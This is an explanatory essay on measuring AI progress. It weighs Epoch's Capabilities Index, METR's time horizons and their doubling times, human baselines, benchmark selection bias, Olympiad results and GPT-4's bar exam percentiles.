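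Most groups have only two to four scores. The two listed for top performers are both 90%, one from a leading GeoBench player and the other from the Olympiad medallist tested on MATH. The medallist's score covers all of MATH, while the index uses only its hardest level. Since leading models already score above 98% on MATH-500, the group's very high estimate probably comes mainly from GeoBench, which tests place recognition. The forecast for October 2027 may therefore depend largely on one player's score.

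The committee score for PRBench Finance is the rate at which experts agreed with one another rather than a test result.

The Lab had to remove 8 of the 38 benchmarks to get these results, and those it kept were mainly technical and scientific. With all 38 included, average people ranked above both skilled generalists and experts.

This happened because the fit bases a test's difficulty on how badly models do on it. On SimpleBench, a set of everyday reasoning questions that AI systems have done poorly on, nine people without special training averaged 83.7%. On a test of visual physics, three volunteers got everything right. The fit rates both tests as difficult, so the people who did well on them get high ability estimates. Skilled generalists took mostly scientific tests, including GPQA Diamond, where they scored below chance.

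The same thing can happen in the three-model example. Suppose Hard consists of visual puzzles that are easy for people, and an average person scores 95% on it and takes no other test. That gives the person an ability of about 2.5. An expert who takes only a science test with a difficulty of 2 and gets half of it right has an ability of 2. The average person ranks above the expert, even though the expert might do just as well on the puzzles and far better on the science.

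The Lab filled some of the gaps with guesses at how each group would have done on the missing tests. Most of the expert groups then moved above average people, but average people still ranked too high. The Lab thinks the remaining error is probably due to missing data, especially the lack of average people's scores on hard tests.

More data would help rank the groups of people, but it can't make a single scale fit both people and models. If people find test X easier than test Y and models find the opposite, no single pair of difficulty ratings is right for both. Models then pass the human level at different times on different kinds of test, so any single date for passing it depends on which tests go into the scale.

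*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) scores each model on four abilities instead of one. Models have passed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning. On tasks that AI systems must do on their own, they were reaching the level of skilled generalists in summer 2026. On fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, they have probably passed average people but not experts. The human groups' positions are still uncertain. Four of the ten runs of the analysis placed them somewhat differently, which moved some of the dates at which models overtake them by months or even years.

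### Are the steps on the scale equal?

The main objection to the 2024 finding is that the combined scale has the same problem with units as single benchmarks. Lewis compares Epoch's index to IQ, where the steps from 85 to 100 and from 100 to 115 count as equal only because of how statisticians construct the scale.

In the three-model example, abilities of 0, 1 and 2 imply steady progress. Replacing each with its exponential gives 1, 2.7 and 7.4, which looks like acceleration. If the curves are redrawn to match the new scale, both versions predict exactly the same scores, so the scores can't determine which is right. The fit produces the first version because the curve is assumed to be logistic.

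The real scores don't settle the choice of curve either. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% predicted scores about as well as the logistic curve. Going from 80% to 90% counts as much as going from 50% to 60% on the straight line, but twice as much on the logistic curve. The comparison tested how well each curve predicts scores, not whether both would show the same bend in 2024.

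The bend would disappear only if a point above about 127, the frontier's level in April 2024, represented little more than half as much ability as a point below it. Changing the curve for every benchmark would not easily produce that difference. Each benchmark covers only part of the scale, and the parts overlap, so distortions near the top of one benchmark often fall in the middle or bottom of another's range.

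A systematic difference between older and newer tests could produce the bend more easily. Most of the older tests in Ho and colleagues' data are multiple choice, while many of the newer ones require models to write code or carry out tasks. The published equation doesn't adjust for guessing, even though guessing alone earns 50% on WinoGrande, the test that sets the scale. This could distort the lower part of the scale more than the upper, though nobody has shown that it accounts for the bend.

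One way to find out would be to follow several groups of models. If the scale is distorted around 127, each group's progress should seem to speed up as it passes that score. If AI progress really sped up in 2024, all the groups should speed up at the same time, whatever their scores. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, passed 127 in July 2024, only three months after the frontier, and that gap is too short to tell the two explanations apart. Small models that passed it much later would be more useful, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that they have fewer benchmark scores.

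Epoch cites METR's time horizons as further support, since their growth also sped up in 2024. Lewis replies that builders choose benchmarks in response to the models available at the time, so the same measurement error could affect both series.

### If builders aim at the frontier

Builders may create too many tests close to the level of current models, because those tests can distinguish the models. In principle, this doesn't bias the fit, because the fit estimates each test's difficulty even if the builder chose it with current models in mind. If we added ten tests to the three-model example, all with a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1, models 1, 2 and 3 should score about 27%, 50% and 73% on each of them. These scores would give the same abilities as before, only more precisely.

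That holds only if the builder chose the difficulty rather than particular items that one model got wrong. Suppose a builder screens one of the new tests against Model 2, which lowers Model 2's score from 50% to 27%. If Model 3 is unaffected and still scores 73%, this test shows a gain of two units between the models instead of the real gain of one. The other tests would reduce the error but not remove it.

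If every new benchmark were screened against models to the same degree, the screening would exaggerate progress every year but would not make it appear to accelerate. Screening can create a false acceleration only if it becomes more common or more severe. Among the 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used, the best-known cases of screening against models are HellaSwag, WinoGrande, SuperGLUE, ANLI and BIG-Bench Hard, all from 2019 to 2022. These benchmarks are more likely to have exaggerated earlier gains than gains made after 2024.

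Bias from the choice of skills is harder to guard against. If builders mostly write new tests in areas where models are improving fastest, the index increasingly measures those areas. A skill covered by several tests also counts several times. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two with the same questions would roughly double its influence. Twenty benchmarks that all show a speed-up may therefore provide much less evidence than twenty independent ones would, especially if most test mathematics and programming.

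The set of benchmarks in the index also keeps changing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that seven were recently added. New benchmarks can change the scores of old models, because the whole scale is refitted. Epoch could check whether they also change the trend by fitting the index separately to each type of skill and comparing when progress in each sped up.

### Rating what each item demands

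Difficulty can also be measured without using models' scores. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses rubrics, written descriptions of different levels of difficulty, to rate how much each test item demands on 19 dimensions. One dimension might be specialised knowledge, where naming the capital of France would rate low and a graduate chemistry question high, regardless of how many models answered either correctly.

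Ratings of this kind would avoid the problem that put average people above experts. A visual puzzle that no model can solve would still have a low rating for specialised knowledge, so solving it would not suggest expertise in chemistry. Researchers could also rate the items in GLUE, MMLU and FrontierMath with the same rubrics to see how much benchmark builders raised the demands from one test to the next, and on which dimensions.

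But the rubrics can be trusted only if people can tell the levels apart and the ratings help predict which items a model will get right. The authors treat both as tests of their approach. Some combinations of demands are also rare in their collection of items, which makes it harder to work out which demand caused a model to fail.

Rubrics don't guarantee equal steps either. Raters may agree that one item is at level 3 and another at level 4 without knowing whether the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. They could still record when models first handled each level, and whether models did so sooner on some dimensions than on others.

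## Measures whose difficulty benchmark builders did not set

Timing people is another way to rate a task's difficulty without using models' scores, and METR does this to measure time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task, picking the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

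### Timing people and fitting the curve

The method has four steps:

1. METR paid professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they could. The original study used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.
2. It set each task's length at the geometric mean of the successful times. One very slow person affects this less than an ordinary average.
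3. It ran each model about eight times on every task and marked each run as a success or a failure.
4. For each model, it fitted a curve of success against the logarithm of task length, then found the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the S-curve from the worked model, with log h as the ability C, log t as the difficulty D and β as the slope a. The difference is that METR gets D from a stopwatch, while Epoch's index estimates it from the models' own scores.

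METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives an average β of about 0.6 for these tasks, with task length measured in doublings. At that slope, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete about 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks. It would complete 80% of tasks that take about 12 minutes.

A 50% success rate can hide large differences between tasks of similar length. METR's regularly updated page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

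How long a task takes a person doesn't depend on whether any model could do it when METR wrote it. If METR added a hundred very long tasks, a model's average score would fall, but its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, should stay about the same. Builders who set each new test's difficulty based on current models' abilities can therefore change a crossing time much more easily than a time horizon.

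Some two-hour tasks are much harder for models than others, so keeping only tasks that current models fail would still lower their time horizons, just as it lowers scores on adversarial tests. Kwa and colleagues criticise this kind of selection in other benchmarks, including HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam.

### From seven months to four

The time horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). The 80% horizon was four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

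METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the collection to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table shows the doubling times with each set of tasks. Both columns of the first row use the original estimates for models from before 2023.

| Models released | Original tasks | Expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
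| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

In the worked model, ability is the logarithm of the horizon, so a constant doubling time means steady progress. Measured in minutes, the same trend accelerates, because each doubling adds more minutes than the last. But if the doubling time gets shorter, progress is accelerating on either scale, and it does get shorter with both sets of tasks.

*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January data, estimates growth at about tenfold a year (doubling every 110 days), up from about threefold before 2024 (doubling every 230 days). It predicts that the pace will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets.

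In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Its note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, about a third of one doubling. Later estimates of the doubling time are around four months. The UK AI Security Institute gave 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).

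By May 2026, METR had added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because very few of the tasks were long enough to show where such a model starts to fail.

In November 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

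### How the choice of tasks affects the trend

METR's change of tasks shows how much design still matters. When METR expanded the set, the estimated horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The models were the same, but the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

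This effect is too small to explain the speed-up. Even with the original tasks, the doubling time was 109 days for models since 2024, compared with 196 days for the whole period. But the two sets share most of their tasks, so a bias in the shared tasks would affect both columns of the table.

Task length may also be an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of task length. Difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost evenly outside that range. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

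An easy stretch like this could create a false acceleration, and the best models went through it in 2024. In METR's January table, the horizon rose from 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling about every 117 days. But it kept growing at about the same rate afterward, doubling every 113 days to reach 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

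Progress was therefore about as fast after the easy stretch as during it. If Fithian is right about the scale, ability may have risen faster in 2025 than in 2024. The figures are rough, since METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

### Whose time counts

Using human time as the unit brings back some of the problems with human baselines. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its expanded set that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the length of the others. Better data would take a lot of work to collect. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours, more than all the timing in the original study.

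If the estimates for long tasks are too high, recent models' horizons will be too. Between November 2023 and November 2025, the best model's horizon doubled about 6.5 times, or once every 116 days. If one of those doublings came from overestimates, the real doubling time would be about 137 days, still well below 207 days.

METR also leaves out failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length. On the longer tasks in the original study, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. If five people finished a task in two hours and five others gave up after six, METR would count it as a two-hour task, although a typical person might need much longer.

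*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with these uncertainties in mind. Taking failed attempts into account raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%, but every version of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. An error that makes every task seem too short by the same factor shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope.

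The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the long tasks would have taken the people who did the short ones more time than METR recorded. METR would then have underestimated the best models' horizons, and the true doubling time would be shorter than its estimate.

Familiarity with the work also greatly affects how long a task takes. When METR tested people on problems from its own software projects, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR's time horizons are closer to contractors' times because most of the people it timed were new to the task.

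This choice can affect the trend as well as the level. Kwa and colleagues also calculated horizons from SWE-bench Verified, whose time estimates are for engineers who already know the code. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. They suspect that the estimates for the easier problems were too low compared with how long contractors would take. An error that varies with task length in this way could make progress look twice as fast.

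### Tidy tasks

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and results that a program can check, and much real work has neither. To see whether this affects the trend, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on both the messier and the less messy half.

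That is some evidence that the tidiness of tasks affects how well AI performs more than how fast it improves. But even the messier tasks had automatic scoring, which companies can also use to train models. In later work, METR found that models did much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. Tidiness could affect the trend more for work that no program can score.

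### Horizons in other kinds of work

In July 2025, METR extended the comparison to nine existing benchmarks and to data on Tesla's self-driving software. For many benchmarks it had only the overall score, so it assumed the same slope as on its software tasks and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. The table shows the results.

| Kind of work | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
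| Software, science questions and mathematics contests | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its visual interface | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving | estimated by a different method | about 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | no meaningful horizon | – |

Models were far worse at using computers than at writing software, but they improved at a similar rate in both. If that continued, they would reach any given horizon in computer use about two years after reaching it in software. A difference in the rate of improvement matters much more. Over five years, a horizon that doubles every 20 months grows eightfold, while one that doubles every three months, as METR found on practice problems for a mathematics contest, grows about a millionfold.

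Human time is a useful measure of difficulty only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. This method failed on videos. In one test, GPT-4o scored only 10 points lower on the longest videos than on the shortest, probably because answering a question about a long video doesn't require many more steps. On GPQA Diamond, longer questions also stopped being harder for the strongest models as those models approached the top score.

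The estimates of human time behind these results are often weak. For the mathematics contest, METR estimated how test-takers would divide three hours among 15 questions. For MATH, Thomas Kwa, one of the researchers, timed himself. He and his colleagues caution that any single benchmark's result is noisy, although all the domains they could measure fit exponential or faster growth.

Most of the benchmarks also came from areas where AI is relatively strong. METR suggests that people may publish benchmarks in areas where progress is about to happen, which would make AI appear to improve faster than it does across all work. The comparison doesn't include MNIST or ImageNet, which METR lists as possible future work. Adding them could show whether the speed-up in the older half of the Dynabench figure also appears when measured in human time.

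### The International Mathematical Olympiad

Exams and contests for people avoid another part of the problem because their organisers choose questions to separate human candidates. Each year, the International Mathematical Olympiad gives secondary-school students six new problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. Because the problems are new, a system can't have memorised their solutions during training. The table shows the best-known AI results.

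| Year | System | Points out of 42 | Points needed for gold | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | 29 | two mathematicians, at the company's request |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think | 35 | 35 | the contest's official graders |
| 2025 | an experimental OpenAI model | 35 | 35 | three former medallists, at the company's request |

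The seven-point gain between 2024 and 2025 equals one more solved problem. It understates how much changed, because in 2024 people first translated the problems into a formal language that a computer can check, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. In 2025, both companies' models read the problems in ordinary English and worked within the contest's time limit.

OpenAI published its model's proofs, so other mathematicians could check them, but the score was still the company's own claim. Official grading has limits too. The organisers said in 2025 that they could not verify how much computing power AI systems had used or whether the systems had received human help.

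The results also depend on which systems companies enter. MathArena, a project that tests models on recent mathematics contests, gave the 2025 problems to publicly available models. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 13 points, six short of a bronze medal. A chart of AI performance that summer would therefore show a score below bronze if it included only public models, but gold level if it used companies' best results.

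These results are strong evidence that AI improved quickly at contest mathematics, but they can't show that it improved at an accelerating rate. Two years of results give only one interval, and the problems and working conditions changed between the two years. A score of 35 points is also only one problem short of the maximum, which leaves little room to measure faster progress in later contests.

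### GPT-4 and the bar exam

Even when an exam was written for people, a model's percentile depends on which people it is compared with. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400, around the 90th percentile, on the Uniform Bar Exam, the test for new lawyers in many US states. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, around the 10th percentile.

In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez re-examined the claim that GPT-4 scored at the 90th percentile. That figure seemed to come from comparing GPT-4 with people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Many of them were retaking the exam after failing the previous July, and February candidates tend to score lower than July candidates. Martínez estimated where GPT-4 would rank among other groups of test takers.

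| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | – |
| July candidates | below the 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

GPT-4's answers were the same in every row, but they ranked near the top against February candidates and slightly below the middle against people who had qualified as lawyers. On essays, GPT-4 did worse than most of the people who passed. Martínez also questioned the essay scores because OpenAI had not used the exam's official graders.

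The choice of group also affects how fast AI seems to improve. The jump from the 10th to the 90th percentile came from a gain of 85 exam points out of 400. Percentiles rise quickly where many candidates have similar scores. Against stronger candidates, the same gain would have raised GPT-4's percentile much less.

### Who chooses what to report

METR's time horizons are the best evidence here that recent progress sped up for reasons other than difficulty targets, but the exact size of the speed-up is uncertain because the lengths of long tasks are estimates.

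The Epoch Capabilities Index, the other series that corrects for difficulty, also shows progress speeding up. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique from November 2026, Naam cites a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By this rule, Epoch's rates imply doubling times of about seven months before April 2024 and four months after, almost the same as METR's. But the two series cover many of the same models, and both focus on programming and other work that a computer can check.

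METR also decides which models to test. In August 2026, its tracker still had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Leaving out a record-breaking model makes progress look slower until METR tests another strong one, whose result can then look like a sudden jump. METR's policy of publishing every estimate it trusts for a public model leaves it less room to report only impressive results. Companies face no such rule when they enter a contest or choose which exam scores to announce.

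Public charts also leave out unreleased models. METR examined some of Anthropic's in autumn 2026. According to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models had improved an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on the company's own version of Epoch's index.

Records of everyday work would avoid tests altogether. Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their staff gave to AI. At OpenAI, the systems succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. At Google, the same success rate was for tasks of about nine minutes. Estimates based on METR's chart and Epoch's index were 33 and 41 times longer. The staff presumably know their own projects well, so the gap between contractors and maintainers could explain much of this difference.

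Naam also found that the length of task OpenAI's systems could handle grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. This is a more serious challenge to the speed-up, because a constant gap between contractors and experienced staff would not change the growth rate. But the finding covers only a few months at one company, and staff choose which tasks to give to AI. If they hand over harder tasks as the models improve, the success rate at each task length can stay flat.
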